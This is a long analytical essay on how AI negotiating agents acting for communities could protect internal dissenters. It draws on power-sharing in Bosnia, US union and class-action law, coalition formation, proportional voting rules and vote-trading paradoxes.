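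Even an exclusion that negotiators accept as temporary can be very hard to end. The international mediators at Dayton reluctantly accepted the ethnic rules after some of the warring parties demanded them, knowing that the rules probably conflicted with human rights. The mediators hoped that Bosnia would phase the rules out, so they inserted a clause that gives the European Convention on Human Rights priority over all other law. But Bosnia's Constitutional Court has held that the Convention does not outrank the constitution. An amendment would have to pass both houses of parliament, including the House of Peoples, where Others cannot hold any of the seats.

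## Safeguards for dissenters inside a group that speaks with one voice

Power sharing protects communities from each other but mostly leaves each one free to decide how it treats members who disagree. A community that sends a bloc agent could add its own protections for these members. American unions and class actions have had the same problem for decades, because in both a single representative can make a deal that binds people who never chose it. Several of the rules that Congress and the courts developed for these cases could be adapted to an AI agent, although a hostile majority could get around most of them.

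### Neglect without hostility

Representatives can serve members badly even when they wish them well. For *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007), the political scientist Dara Strolovitch surveyed 286 American organisations that speak for groups such as women, racial minorities and the poor, and interviewed officials at 40 of them. She asked each organisation about one policy issue that affected the whole population, one that affected all its constituents about equally, one that affected a relatively privileged subgroup, and one that affected a subgroup with a further disadvantage. For women's organisations, these were Social Security, violence against women, affirmative action in higher education, and welfare reform. Respondents rated their organisation's activity on each issue from 1 (not active) to 5 (very active), and estimated what share of their constituents it affected.

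Most organisations were significantly less active on the disadvantaged subgroup's issue than on the privileged subgroup's. This was true even when the disadvantaged subgroup's issue affected more people, and after Strolovitch controlled for other explanations. Her paper *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power* contains the most extreme figures. Of 66 economic justice organisations, only eight had done anything about public funding for reproductive health services, an issue that mainly affects women on low incomes. The average rating across all 66 was 1.16, the lowest in the study. If the other 58 all rated themselves 1, the eight active ones averaged only about 2.3.

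A division of labour between organisations doesn't explain this result. Reproductive rights groups did somewhat more work on public funding, but they worked much harder on late-term abortion and insurance coverage. In the interviews, officials often assumed that another organisation would deal with a disadvantaged subgroup's problem, or that gains for everyone would eventually reach that subgroup. One director said his group occasionally signed on to "other people's stuff". According to *Do Interest Groups Represent the Disadvantaged?* (2006), an earlier article by Strolovitch, this happened despite a sincere desire to represent disadvantaged members.

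Strolovitch's ratings come from the organisations themselves, and the issues she compared may differ in other ways, such as how easy they were to win. Her subgroups also differ from the 40 opponents of P in A, because a poor woman usually agrees with her women's organisation about what is good but needs some of it more urgently than other members do. The study is therefore weaker evidence about members who oppose the majority than about members who share its aims but rank them differently. A bloc agent could also neglect members who rank A's aims differently if its mandate listed those aims without recording how much each one mattered to whom.

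Representatives also neglect people who disagree with them outright. Trowbridge (2022) cites the legal scholar Derrick Bell, who argued in 1976 that civil rights lawyers kept pressing for racially balanced schools when many of the Black parents they represented cared more about school quality.

Some organisations try to correct for their neglect of disadvantaged subgroups. Scholars Strategy Network's *Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?* describes special decision rules that move a subgroup's issues up the agenda, and places for its members on the staff and board. These measures depend on leaders who want to do better, whereas members of a union or a class action have some protection even when their leaders don't.

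### Unions and the duty of fair representation

When most workers in an American bargaining unit choose a union, it becomes the exclusive representative of all of them. The employer may not bargain with anyone else, so workers who voted against the union lose the right to a representative of their own.

In *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad Co* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what a union owes workers it represents but does not admit as members. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen represented every fireman on the railroad but did not admit Black firemen. In 1940, without telling the Black firemen, it asked 21 railroads for contract changes that would eventually exclude all of them from the job. The agreement it reached in 1941 capped Black firemen at half the firemen in each class of service and gave all vacancies to white men until the railroad met the cap.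 Steele, a Black fireman, lost a good job on passenger trains to white men with less seniority. He was out of work for 16 days and was then given harder work for less pay.

Alabama's highest court held that the union had no duty to protect the minority, however badly it treated them. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that Congress had given the union powers like those of a legislature, and that a power to act for others brings a duty to use it on their behalf. The union had to represent every fireman fairly, impartially and in good faith, without hostile discrimination. Where necessary, it also had to consider the views of workers it would not admit, and give them notice and a hearing before it acted. Steele could ask a court for an injunction and damages. The Court did not make him go first to the railway industry's complaints board, partly because unions like the one he was suing chose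 many of its members.

The duty still lets a union make a contract that hurts some workers if it has a relevant reason, such as seniority or skill, and later courts have given unions wide discretion. The same duty on a bloc agent would help a member whom the leaders had singled out for bad treatment, but it would do little for the 40 opponents of P, who would lose simply because more members disagreed with them.

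#### Why minority workers could not bargain separately

*Emporium Capwell Co. v. Western Addition Community Organization* (1975) concerned workers who did not trust their union to act for them. In 1968, employees of a San Francisco department store complained of racial discrimination in assignments and promotions. Their union investigated, agreed with them, and took the matter to a board of three union and three management members. Four employees thought this process was too slow and too focused on individual cases. They walked out of the hearing and demanded to negotiate with the company's president. Two of them, Hollins and Hawkins, picketed the store and called for a boycott, and the company fired them.

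The Court of Appeals held that the law might protect the two men. It told the labour board to ask whether the union was remedying the discrimination "to the fullest extent possible" by the fastest and most effective means. The Supreme Court disagreed, in an opinion by Thurgood Marshall, who had spent much of his career as a civil rights lawyer. Marshall pointed to three protections that workers already had. Workers in a bargaining unit must have enough in common that the unit doesn't submerge a minority with very different interests. A 1959 law gives members democratic rights inside their union. And the union owes everyone it represents a duty of fair representation.

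Marshall's strongest argument was that separate bargaining might hurt the workers it was supposed to help. The protesters wanted the store to move people from several minority groups into high-commission departments, which had a limited number of jobs. If each group bargained for itself, the groups would compete with each other and clash with workers whose contract protected them from transfers to lower-paid jobs. The union had also needed the testimony of the men who walked out.

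The strongest opposing argument is that exclusive representation makes a minority depend on how hard the majority's union chooses to fight for it. A union can meet its duty of fair representation while giving a minority's problem little priority, as the organisations Strolovitch studied did with their own minorities' problems. Justice Douglas, the only dissenter, wrote that the decision made the workers prisoners of the union.

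Marshall replied that they could still sue under civil rights law, but this protection has since weakened. In *14 Penn Plaza v. Pyett* (2009), the Court allowed union contracts that clearly require members to take discrimination claims to arbitration instead of court. *Prisoners of the Union*, a critical law article, traces this result to the emphasis on exclusivity in *Emporium Capwell*.

Marshall's argument is convincing when several groups compete for the same few jobs. It is weaker when a minority wants something that barely burdens other members. It also depends on dissenters having somewhere else to seek help if their representative fails them. The tribunal deal offered to Ruth's community is therefore worse than it looks, because a bloc agent would be trading away its own members' access to the civil courts.

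### Class actions and separate representation

In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. They must fairly and adequately protect the interests of the whole class, and a court must approve any settlement. In most suits for money, members can opt out and sue for themselves.

*Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997) arose from a settlement between 20 former asbestos manufacturers and lawyers for people exposed to their products. The class may have included millions of people, some already ill and others who might not fall ill for decades, if ever. Those already ill wanted generous payments immediately, while the others needed a fund that would last and keep up with inflation. But nine lead plaintiffs, some ill and some not, represented the entire class. Their settlement had no adjustment for inflation, and it limited how many claims the companies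 would pay each year.

A trial judge found the settlement fair, but the Supreme Court still rejected the class because the deal came with "no structural assurance of fair and adequate representation" for the different groups. The Court reasoned that a judge's opinion of the final deal was not enough, because lawyers who can only settle a case cannot threaten to go to trial if the offer is too low. The judge also sees a bargain that both sides want approved, without the evidence that a real contest would have produced. Gordon (2023) likewise argues that courts may not replace the requirements for certifying a class with a judgement about fairness.

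Two years later, in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard Corp.* (1999), the Court considered an asbestos settlement that members could not leave. To address conflicts between members, it required separate subclasses, each with its own lawyers, for people with present claims and people with future claims. The Court also saw a conflict between people exposed before and after 1959, the year the company's main insurance policy ended, because claims from earlier exposure were worth more. It acknowledged that such subdivision has to stop somewhere.

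Opting out is a weak substitute for separate representation when people don't know they have something to lose. Trial Lawyers for Public Justice, which sided with the objectors in *Amchem*, noted that the settlement bound everyone who didn't opt out by the deadline, including people who weren't ill and didn't know they had been exposed to asbestos. The Supreme Court doubted whether any notice could be adequate for such a group.

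The best argument against strict requirements for separate representation is that they can leave everyone worse off. Each extra subclass adds another set of lawyers and another party that can hold up a deal. In 1991, a committee of federal judges reported that lawyers and other costs took nearly twice as much of the money as asbestos victims did, and that future victims might get nothing. The argument for the requirements is that a lawyer who represents two groups can pay one with the other's money, and a judge who sees only the result may not notice.

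Under a compromise Congress adopted in 1994, an asbestos company in bankruptcy can move its asbestos claims into a trust if at least 75 percent of present claimants who vote approve and the court appoints a representative for future claimants. This gives future claimants their own advocate but no veto. AI should make extra negotiators much cheaper than extra lawyers, so a bloc agent could give separate negotiators to smaller subgroups than a court can, but this would not make it easier to get them all to agree.

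### Six safeguards for a bloc agent

A community could build versions of these protections into the rules that govern its agent.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | Who checks it | How a hostile majority could empty it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional internal budget | A ballot shows a minority above a set size, such as 10 percent | An accountant whom both groups accept | Leave the most important issues outside the budget |
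| Separate sub-agent for a minority | A set number of members declare a conflict with the majority | An outside arbitrator, who decides whether the conflict is real | Merge the minority with members who want something else |
| Recorded dissent | A set number of members sign a statement before the agent receives its mandate | The other communities' agents, which confirm that they received it | Rewrite the statement or punish the people who signed it |
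| Ratification by both majority and minority | A deal covers an issue on which a minority has declared itself | An independent vote counter | Register loyal members as dissenters |
| Outside audit | A fixed date, or a complaint from any member | An auditor whom the majority cannot dismiss | Withhold the agent's records |
| Opt-out on named issues | A member gives notice before a deadline | The other communities, which leave her units out of the count | Bundle the issue with something she needs |

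A sub-agent would represent a minority the way a lawyer represents a subclass. It would take instructions only from the minority, see every offer, and object to terms before the bloc agent accepted them. Unlike a personal agent, it could not make its own deals with B or C, so A would still speak with one voice. The arbitrator would need to prevent A from grouping dissenters with conflicting views. If A put its 40 opponents of P in the same minority as 45 members who think P is too weak, the 45 would outvote the opponents on what their shared sub-agent should say.

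A recorded dissent is the easiest of the six safeguards to provide. The other communities would learn from it how many members disagree and why, which is enough to satisfy one of the four measures of how dissenters fare, but it wouldn't move any units. Giving the number of signatories without their names would make retaliation harder, but somebody would then have to verify the number.

Ratification by both groups is much stronger, since it gives dissenters a veto. But if members choose their own label, the majority can take over the minority's vote. Suppose 41 of the 60 supporters of P register as opponents. The minority group then has 81 members and approves the deal by 41 votes to 40, while the remaining 19 supporters approve it for the majority group. In C, where only 10 members dissent, 11 infiltrators would be enough. Closing the register before anyone knows what the deal contains would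 help, but an organised majority could plan ahead. Bosnia's Croats make a similar complaint about Bosniac votes for the Croat seat in the presidency.

An audit could work better for an AI agent than for a union official, because the auditor can run the agent again. She could put a copy through simulated negotiations with and without the dissenters' instructions in its mandate. If the results never differ, the instructions probably have no effect. This would catch an agent that mentions the dissenters' wishes but gives them no weight. However, simulated opponents may behave differently from real ones, and the auditor needs the version of the agent that the community used.

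An opt-out mostly protects a member's conscience, because P would pass even if every dissenter withheld her unit. A member who opts out at least stops contributing to something she thinks is wrong, and may also be free of the duties the deal creates. But if the agent trades P as part of a package that includes the programme for the poor, she might lose the programme too by opting out.

All six safeguards depend on rules, and if 51 members of A can change those rules at any time, the safeguards last only as long as the majority tolerates them. Dissenters should therefore also ask that any amendment require their consent or take effect only after the current negotiations end.

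### What 40 units would change

Suppose A gives its 40 opponents of P an internal budget of 40 units, which the bloc agent must use as they direct, while B and C continue to vote as blocs. P then passes by 160 to 140 instead of 200 to 100. The dissenters cut the lead by four fifths but still lose. If B gives its own 40 opponents the same right, P fails by 120 to 180. The budget helps A's dissenters much more if B adopts one too, but neither majority has much reason to go first, because voting as a bloc lets it cast its community's whole weight.

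The two groups in A would also waste most of their units, because casting 60 for P and 40 against has the same effect as casting 20 for it. If units can move between issues, each group could withdraw 40 from the vote and spend them on something both want, such as the programme for the poor. P would then pass by 120 to 100, the same lead of 20, and A would have 80 units to spend elsewhere. Ord describes the same trade between two donors who disagree about gun control. Without the budget, the majority would have no reason to accept this trade, because it could cast all 100 units for P.

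Dissenters gain more when they and the majority care about different issues. Suppose again that majority members place nine tenths of the total value on the first of two issues and dissenters place nine tenths on the second. If both groups divide their budgets in the same proportions, the majority wins the first issue by 54 units to 4, and the dissenters win the second by 36 to 6. Nobody has to compare how strongly different people feel, because each group uses only its own units. But a majority that knew the dissenters' plan could put 20 units on the first issue and 40 on the second, and win both.

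The majority also keeps control of everything that can't be divided. It decides which issues A raises and whether A promises, for example, to end a public campaign. These may be the most valuable things A has to offer, and a minority with 40 percent of the budget may have no say over them.

### How internal division affects the bargain

In *Emporium Capwell*, the Supreme Court recognised that a union has a legitimate interest in presenting a united front. A community may resist all of these safeguards for the same reason. The political scientist Robert Putnam showed in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) that whether visible division weakens a negotiator depends on what the dissenters want.

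Putnam described international negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators look for a tentative agreement with each other, and each then needs approval at home. He called the agreements that a side would approve its win-set. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. But a negotiator with a small win-set can truthfully say that her people would reject anything less, which may get her better terms. This draws on Thomas Schelling's idea that a negotiator can gain from being unable to make concessions.

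Suppose the other communities want A to end a public campaign and will pay at most 8 per member. A's majority would accept 3 or more, while its dissenters care more about the campaign and want at least 6. Suppose also that the two sides settle halfway between the most the other communities will pay and the least A can accept. If a deal needs only a simple majority in A, each member gets 5.5. If the majority and the dissenters both have to ratify it, each member gets 7, so the dissenters' veto raises everyone's payment by 1.5. But if the other communities will pay at most 5, A can reach a deal at 4 under a simple majority and no deal if both groups have to agree, because the dissenters want at least 6.

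The effect reverses if the dissenters would settle for less. If the other side learns that the 40 dissenters would accept a payment of 1, it can publicise that offer and try to persuade just 11 of the other 60 members, enough for a majority of 51. Liu's tests of AI negotiators showed that such a disclosure can be very costly. Requiring both the dissenters and the other members to ratify a deal gives some protection here too, because the other side would then have to persuade 31 of the 60.

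The same 40 people can strengthen A in one negotiation and weaken it in another. When A bargains with B, which wants P to pass, A's agent can point to the 40 opponents and ask for more in return for A's support. When A bargains with C, which wants P to fail, the agent would prefer to hide the 40, because they would give up P for nothing. A's leaders will therefore be tempted to record dissent selectively. One remedy is to send the record to a neutral mediator, like the one Forethought proposes, who could use it to look for deals without showing it to C. Another is to set the disclosure rules before A knows who it will bargain with.

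Internal division can also make a deal possible. Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. In each government, some officials already wanted the policy that foreigners were asking for but couldn't get it adopted. Foreign pressure strengthened their position at home. A's 40 opponents of P might use pressure from C in the same way, but C would need to know they exist, and a bloc agent that presents A as united would hide them.

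## How personal agents form coalitions across communities

The safeguards above leave the majority in control of a community's rules, but a dissenter with a personal agent can look for help in other communities without the majority's permission. In A, 40 people oppose P, as do 40 in B and 90 in C. How much this helps the dissenters in A depends on how easily all these people can find each other and what they can do together.

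### From one member's wishes to a joint commitment

Suppose Daniel, who opposes P in A, wants an independent legal clinic for people whom P would harm. His agent first uses its conversations with him to write a statement of his priorities. The statement covers what he wants, how much of his one unit he would spend on it, what he would give up on other matters, and what the agent must keep private. Privacy is important if his neighbours don't know that he disagrees with them.

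The agent then searches for other agents whose members want the same thing. Krier suggests protecting privacy with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing anything else. Daniel's agent could use one to show that it acts for a real member of A who has a unit to spend, without giving his name. This works less well for very small groups. If only one family in A has ever complained about P, people will soon work out who made an anonymous request for a clinic.

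Agents that find each other can pool resources if their members want the same thing. They can also trade votes, which only requires their members to have different priorities. For example, Daniel might support a stranger's harbour scheme in return for the stranger's vote against P.

The last step is commitment. Money is fairly easy to commit, because a third party can hold everyone's units, release them if the total reaches the project's price by a deadline, and return them otherwise. Votes are harder to commit. In a secret ballot, Daniel can't check that the stranger kept the bargain, and letting agents prove how they voted would make it easier to buy votes or intimidate voters. Krier accepts that agents would still need courts to enforce their contracts. The process assumes that each agent reports its member's wishes faithfully.

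### Paying for a project together

The clinic costs 70 units, and each person has one.

| Who pays | Units available | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 dissenters in A | 40 | Cannot afford it |
| The 80 dissenters in A and B | 80 | 0.875 |
| All 170 opponents of P | 170 | 0.41 |

A's dissenters can't pay for the clinic alone, but they can with B's dissenters. Each of the 80 would pay 0.875 units, so she gains if the clinic is worth more than that to her. However, she would gain even more if the other 79 covered the cost, which they could do at 0.886 units each. The agents can prevent this free riding by making the offer lapse unless all 80 sign, but then a single refusal ends the project. Alternatively, the clinic could serve only contributors, which would be possible for legal advice but not for something like a campaign against P.

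Adding C's 90 opponents more than halves the price, but the 80 dissenters from A and B would then be a minority in a coalition of 170, and C's members might prefer a clinic in C. A coalition has its own dissenters, although its members can leave it more easily than they can leave a religion.

Two bloc agents could strike the same deal if each community gave its dissenters a proportional internal budget. Each agent would contribute 35 of its dissenters' 40 units, which is again 0.875 per dissenter. Personal agents therefore don't make the deal cheaper, but the two arrangements differ in who controls the money and the negotiation.

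With internal budgets, A's majority writes the rules and could exclude projects that embarrass it. A's agent also conducts the talks, and may press less hard for a clinic that most of A dislikes. By default, 21 of the 40 dissenters can decide how to spend all 40 units. With personal agents, 35 people in each community could pay one unit each and leave the other ten out. But a bloc agent could offer things that no group of members can, such as a room for the clinic in a building that A owns.

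### Krier's market for agreements

Krier expects this kind of cooperation to become routine. Today, if a company wants to increase a factory's emissions, 10,000 residents may each lose a little and have no easy way to organise. In his proposal, their agents would form a coalition almost instantly and name a collective price for accepting the pollution. He calls such alliances "flash coalitions" and compares them to a digital union. Members of a value community could use them as easily as neighbours could, since the agents would match people by what they want, regardless of their community.

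Krier also anticipates that some people will demand absurd prices. When a developer needs every homeowner's consent, each has a reason to hold out. He proposes a voluntary bargaining club in which each member privately enters the lowest payment she would accept. Software then turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same payment for everyone. He argues that members do best by answering honestly, because exaggerating risks losing the deal and doesn't increase a member's own payment.

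The club removes the incentive to exaggerate for everyone except the member with the highest minimum price. Suppose 39 members would accept 1 and one would accept 3. If everybody must agree and everybody gets the same, the price is 3 each, or 120 in total. If the last member claims 4, the total rises to 160, and she gains whenever the developer would have paid that much.

Krier proposes two further remedies for holdouts. People who repeatedly name extreme prices would lose voting weight or pay a regular charge in proportion to the price they claim. A coalition that vetoes a project would also have to reimburse the people who lose by the veto. These rules make sense for a homeowner who exaggerates how much she values the view from her house, but they are harsher on a dissenter with a moral objection. Someone who believes that embryo research kills people may sincerely name a price of 1,000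 units, and a yearly charge of 2 percent would then cost her 20 units when she has only one unit to spend.

For questions about a community's values, Krier would replace payments with votes that count equally regardless of wealth. He leaves the starting point for bargaining, including who has which rights, to existing law and democratic politics. A dissenter's position therefore depends heavily on what ordinary majorities decide before her agent starts work.

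Krier also concedes that better coordination could let minorities hold majorities hostage. Suppose 300 people split 140 to 140 on a budget, and the other 20 don't care about it. The 20 can demand a favour from either side in return for their votes. Small parties in coalition governments already do this, but personal agents would let a group of 20 form for a single vote and dissolve the next day. Krier says only that this will need "clever mechanisms". It is hard to design a mechanism that stops the 20 without also weakening A's dissenters, because people who want P will tend to see a coalition that can block it as holding them hostage.

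### Whether dissenters have allies elsewhere

Sociologists and political scientists call a lasting social division, such as one of religion or class, a cleavage. Two cleavages are cross-cutting if people on the same side of one are often on different sides of the other. They reinforce each other if, for example, all the Catholics are poor and all the Protestants rich.

Georg Simmel, in *Conflict and the Web of Group Affiliations* (1955 in English), described modern individuals as belonging to many overlapping social circles. A woman may share a faith with one set of people, a profession with another and a neighbourhood with a third, so no single group defines her. Seymour Martin Lipset argued in *Political Man* (1960) that people with ties to opposing sides tend to hold milder views, which makes democracy more stable. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl described American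 policy as the work of shifting minorities rather than a fixed majority. If this is right, the winners of one dispute have a reason to treat the losers decently, since they may need their votes in a later one.

#### Measuring overlap

Selway (2011), in *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures*, defines perfect cross-cutting as statistical independence. If cleavages are perfectly cross-cutting, knowing someone's religion tells you nothing about her class. His score is 1 − V, where V is Cramér's V, a standard measure of association. To calculate V, one compares the observed number of people in each combination of groups, O, with the number expected under independence, E:

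V = √( Σ(O − E)²/E ÷ (n × m) )

Here n is the number of people, and m is one less than the number of groups in the cleavage with fewer groups. The score is 1 when the cleavages are independent and 0 when they coincide.

In the running example, the two cleavages are a person's community and her position on P. If they were independent, each community would have about 43 supporters of P and 57 opponents. In fact, A and B each have 60 supporters and 40 opponents, while C has 10 supporters and 90 opponents, so V is about 0.48 and the score is 0.52. Between A and B alone, the score is 1 because both communities have the same split.

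An older measure, by Rae and Taylor, counts pairs of people who are on the same side of one cleavage and opposite sides of the other. In the example, these are 43 percent of all pairs. About 30 percent of all pairs are from different communities and agree on P, and 13 percent are from the same community and disagree. The 30 percent figure seems more useful to a dissenter's agent, because it counts potential alliances across communities.

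Neither measure shows whether a given dissenter can win. If every community split 98 to 2, Selway's score would be a perfect 1, but only six of 300 people would be dissenters. Besides allies in other communities, Dahl's argument requires majorities that change from one issue to the next. A community whose members agree on most things may rarely produce them.

#### Evidence from Mali and from civil wars

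Mali has many ethnic groups, but its parties don't form along ethnic lines, and ethnicity poorly predicts how people vote. Dunning and Harrison (2010), in *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Voting*, attribute this partly to *cousinage*, or joking cousinship, a traditional alliance between families with particular surnames, often from different ethnic groups. When a Keita meets a Coulibaly, they may exchange a standard set of jokes even if they are strangers.

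*Natural and Field Experiments* (Dunning, 2008) describes how the researchers tested the idea. People in Bamako, the capital, watched a video of a political speech and then judged the speaker. The researchers varied only what they told viewers about his surname, which indicated whether he belonged to the viewer's ethnic group and whether he was a joking cousin. In two other conditions, they either gave no surname or said he shared the viewer's. In early trials, viewers identified the speaker's ethnicity from his surname 75 percent of the time but often misjudged whether he was a joking cousin, so the researchers revised their list of more than 200 surnames before the main study.

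The working paper *Cross-cutting cleavages and ethnic voting* (Dunning and Harrison, 2009) reports that both kinds of tie made a politician's promises more credible, and that neither became the main reason for a vote. This is encouraging for alliances between communities, because viewers trusted an outsider more when they had another connection to him. But families have maintained these ties for centuries, and a new alliance between two AI agents may not inspire the same trust.

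Gubler and Selway (2012) studied more than 100 countries and found that civil war was on average nearly twelve times less likely to begin where class, region and religion cut across ethnicity. They argue that rebel leaders in such societies find it harder to spread their message and control their followers. Dissenters could benefit from this weaker control even in peacetime. But the countries also differ in other ways, and a low risk of war doesn't show that dissenters get what they want.

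Overlap also doesn't guarantee an alliance. Dunning summarises Daniel Posner's comparison of the Chewa and the Tumbuka, two peoples who live on both sides of the border between Zambia and Malawi. They are political rivals in Malawi, where each is large enough to compete for power alone, but allies in Zambia, where each is too small to do so. Dissenters in A and B likewise have the most reason to cooperate when neither group can succeed alone.

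### When a coalition is entitled to a share

The 80 dissenters can fund a clinic because they own their units. When all 300 people choose together, the 80 can still be outvoted on every choice. Suppose the communities choose five public projects from a long list. Each person marks every project she approves of, and the five projects with the most approvals win. If 220 people approve the same five projects and the other 80 approve only the clinic, the 80 get nothing.

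Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2017), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, define a minimum standard, justified representation, that this result fails. When n people choose k options, any group of at least n/k people who all approve the same option must include at least one person who approves at least one of the chosen options. With 300 people and five projects, n/k is 60. A's 40 dissenters are too few to meet this threshold alone, but together with B's dissenters they number 80, so the clinic must be one of the five.

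The guarantee is stronger than the phrase "at least one of them" suggests. If one of the 80 also approves a winning concert hall, the other 79 are still more than 60, so they can still claim the clinic. The guarantee lapses only when 21 of the 80 approve another winner, leaving the other 59 without a winner they approve.

Extended justified representation protects larger groups. If all members of a group of at least ℓ × n/k people approve the same ℓ options, at least one of them must approve at least ℓ of the chosen options. The 220 could therefore claim three projects, since 3 × 60 is 180, but not four. All 170 opponents of P could claim two if they agreed on two.

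The rule now called the method of equal shares, which Peters and Skowron proposed in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (2020), meets the extended standard and works much like pooling by personal agents. Each person gets an equal budget, here one unit, and each project costs 60 units. Supporters of a project split its cost, and the rule first buys the project that costs each supporter least. The 220 can afford three projects and have 40 units left. The 80 pay 0.75 units each for the clinic. Neither group can then afford another project, so filling the fifth place requires an additional rule.

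These guarantees require no list of recognised groups. Suppose the communities instead reserved one project for each of A, B and C, and chose the other two by a vote of all 300 people. The majorities in A and B would choose their communities' projects, and the clinic could lose every contest although 80 people want it. Under justified representation, the group is defined by its members' ballots, so they never have to declare themselves a minority. A reserved place is still better for very small groups, as it may be for Bosnia's Roma. A fourth community with 20 members, for example, would be far below the threshold for justified representation.

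The threshold depends on how many projects people choose at once. With eight projects it would be 37.5, so A's dissenters could claim one without B's help. With a single project it would be 300, so everybody would have to agree. The guarantee doesn't help with P itself, because the communities can't adopt both P and its opposite. It also requires the ballot to include a project that both groups of dissenters support. If A's dissenters oppose P for religious reasons and B's because it is expensive, they may have no project in common.

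### Dissenters whom coalitions don't help

Some dissenters will have no allies outside their community. If members dispute the meaning of a scripture, their personal agents may find outsiders who want the same law, but probably none who care which reading the community teaches. A wife whose religious tribunal refuses her a divorce is more likely to find allies, since women in other communities may have the same problem. They could pay for lawyers together, although the tribunal would keep its power over her unless the law changed.

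Majorities can form coalitions too. If all three communities split 60 to 40 the same way, the 120 dissenters can find each other, but so can the 180 people who outvote them. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups have an advantage in politics because they organise more easily than large ones. Cheap agents would reduce this advantage. Krier welcomes the change because it would give a voice to groups such as the many people whose rents rise when a few homeowners block new housing. But it would hurt a small group of dissenters that has relied on being better organised than its opponents.

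The two sides may also spend their units cancelling out each other's efforts. If the 80 dissenters fund a campaign against P, the 130 supporters can fund a larger one for it. Personal agents could look for a deal like the one between Ord's two donors. It would have to cover most people on both sides, because a few members who kept paying for campaigns would undermine it.

### Vote trades and the people left out

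Vote trading lets people give up influence where they care little and gain it where they care a lot, which seems ideal for dissenters. In the 1960s, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock presented it as a remedy for the defects of majority voting. William Riker and Steven Brams challenged this view in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973) with an example in which three voters decide on six proposals by majority. Casella and Macé work through the example in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (2020). The table shows what each voter gains or loses if a proposal passes.

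| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 |

Each proposal has two supporters, so all six pass, and each voter gets a total of 2. But Voter 3 strongly opposes X, which Voter 2 mildly supports, and Voter 2 strongly opposes Y, which Voter 3 mildly supports. Voter 2 agrees to vote against X if Voter 3 votes against Y, and both proposals fail. Voters 2 and 3 each gain 2, while Voter 1 loses 6 and so has reasons to make trades of her own.

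| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After 2 and 3 trade on X and Y | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After 1 and 2 trade on W and Z | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After 1 and 3 trade on T and V | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade benefits both of the voters who make it, but together the trades leave everyone worse off. This happens because each trade harms the third voter, and neither trader has any reason to count that harm.

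Larger coalitions prevent some of these losses. Casella and Macé report a proof by Casella and Palfrey that if any group of voters may trade, there is always a sequence of trades that ends in a stable outcome, from which no group wants to trade further. Nobody can then gain without somebody else losing. But a stable outcome can still be bad for a dissenter. If Voters 2 and 3 follow their first trade with another on W and V, the result is stable, but they get 5 each while Voter 1 falls from 2 to −8. Anticipating later trades doesn't solve the problem either, because in one model of voters who do this, there may be no stable outcome that trading can reach.

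The same thing could happen to A's dissenters. Under a head count, P fails by 130 to 170. Its supporters need 21 opponents to change sides, and could win over 21 people in C by offering to vote for a harbour that those people care about more than P. P then passes by 151 to 149. A's dissenters lose, although their agents made no mistake and they traded nothing away. A single member of C could get little in return for switching, because one vote would not change the result. Personal agents would make it much easier to assemble a group of 21.

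Buying votes with money can also leave people outside the trade worse off. In another example from Casella and Macé, a proposal is worth 12 to Ann and 10 to Alex, and would cost Bob 30. If Bob paid each of them 13 for their votes, all three would be better off than if the proposal passed. But he needs only one vote to block it. If he pays Alex 11, Alex gains 1, Bob gains 19, and Ann loses 12 without compensation.

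Whoever assembles proposals into packages has a different kind of power, because they can get voters to pass a set of projects that leaves everyone worse off. Casella and Macé describe a result by Câmara and Eguia in which three voters each have a project worth 3 to its owner and −2 to each of the others. Voted on separately, each project fails by two votes to one. All three together would leave each voter at −1, so everyone would reject that package too. But an agenda setter can cut each project in half and offer three packages, each combining halves of two different projects. The two owners each gain 0.5 from their package and outvote the third voter. All three packages pass, and every voter ends up at −1.

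Recognising the trick doesn't help a voter who acts alone. If an owner's two allies won't change course, rejecting a package leaves her 0.5 worse off and may not stop the other two. Personal agents would therefore need to agree on a joint refusal, and the mediator who assembles packages for them needs to be neutral. Dissenters comparing bloc agents with personal agents should ask who sets the agenda in each case.

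### Saving votes for what matters most

Storable votes give people some of the benefits of trading without requiring a partner. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed them in *Storable Votes* (2005). Each person receives a stock of votes and can spread them over several decisions as she likes. Someone who cares mostly about P can save her votes for it and cast none on the harbour.

Suppose 300 people each have five votes to divide as they like among five decisions, and everyone votes at the same time. A's 40 dissenters have 200 votes. If the other 260 people all oppose the dissenters, they can put 260 votes on each decision and win every time. If B's dissenters join A's, the 80 have 400 votes and their 220 opponents have 1,100. The opponents can put 400 votes on at most two of the five decisions. So if the 80 put all their votes on one decision chosen at random, they will win it at least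 60 percent of the time, however their opponents vote.

In general, a united majority can defeat a minority on all k decisions if the minority has fewer than n/(k + 1) members. Here that threshold is 50 people, close to the threshold of 60 for justified representation. A's dissenters fall below both thresholds alone but meet them together with B's. But the minority has to keep its plan secret, as with an internal budget. If people vote on the decisions one after another, opponents can see how many votes the 80 have left.

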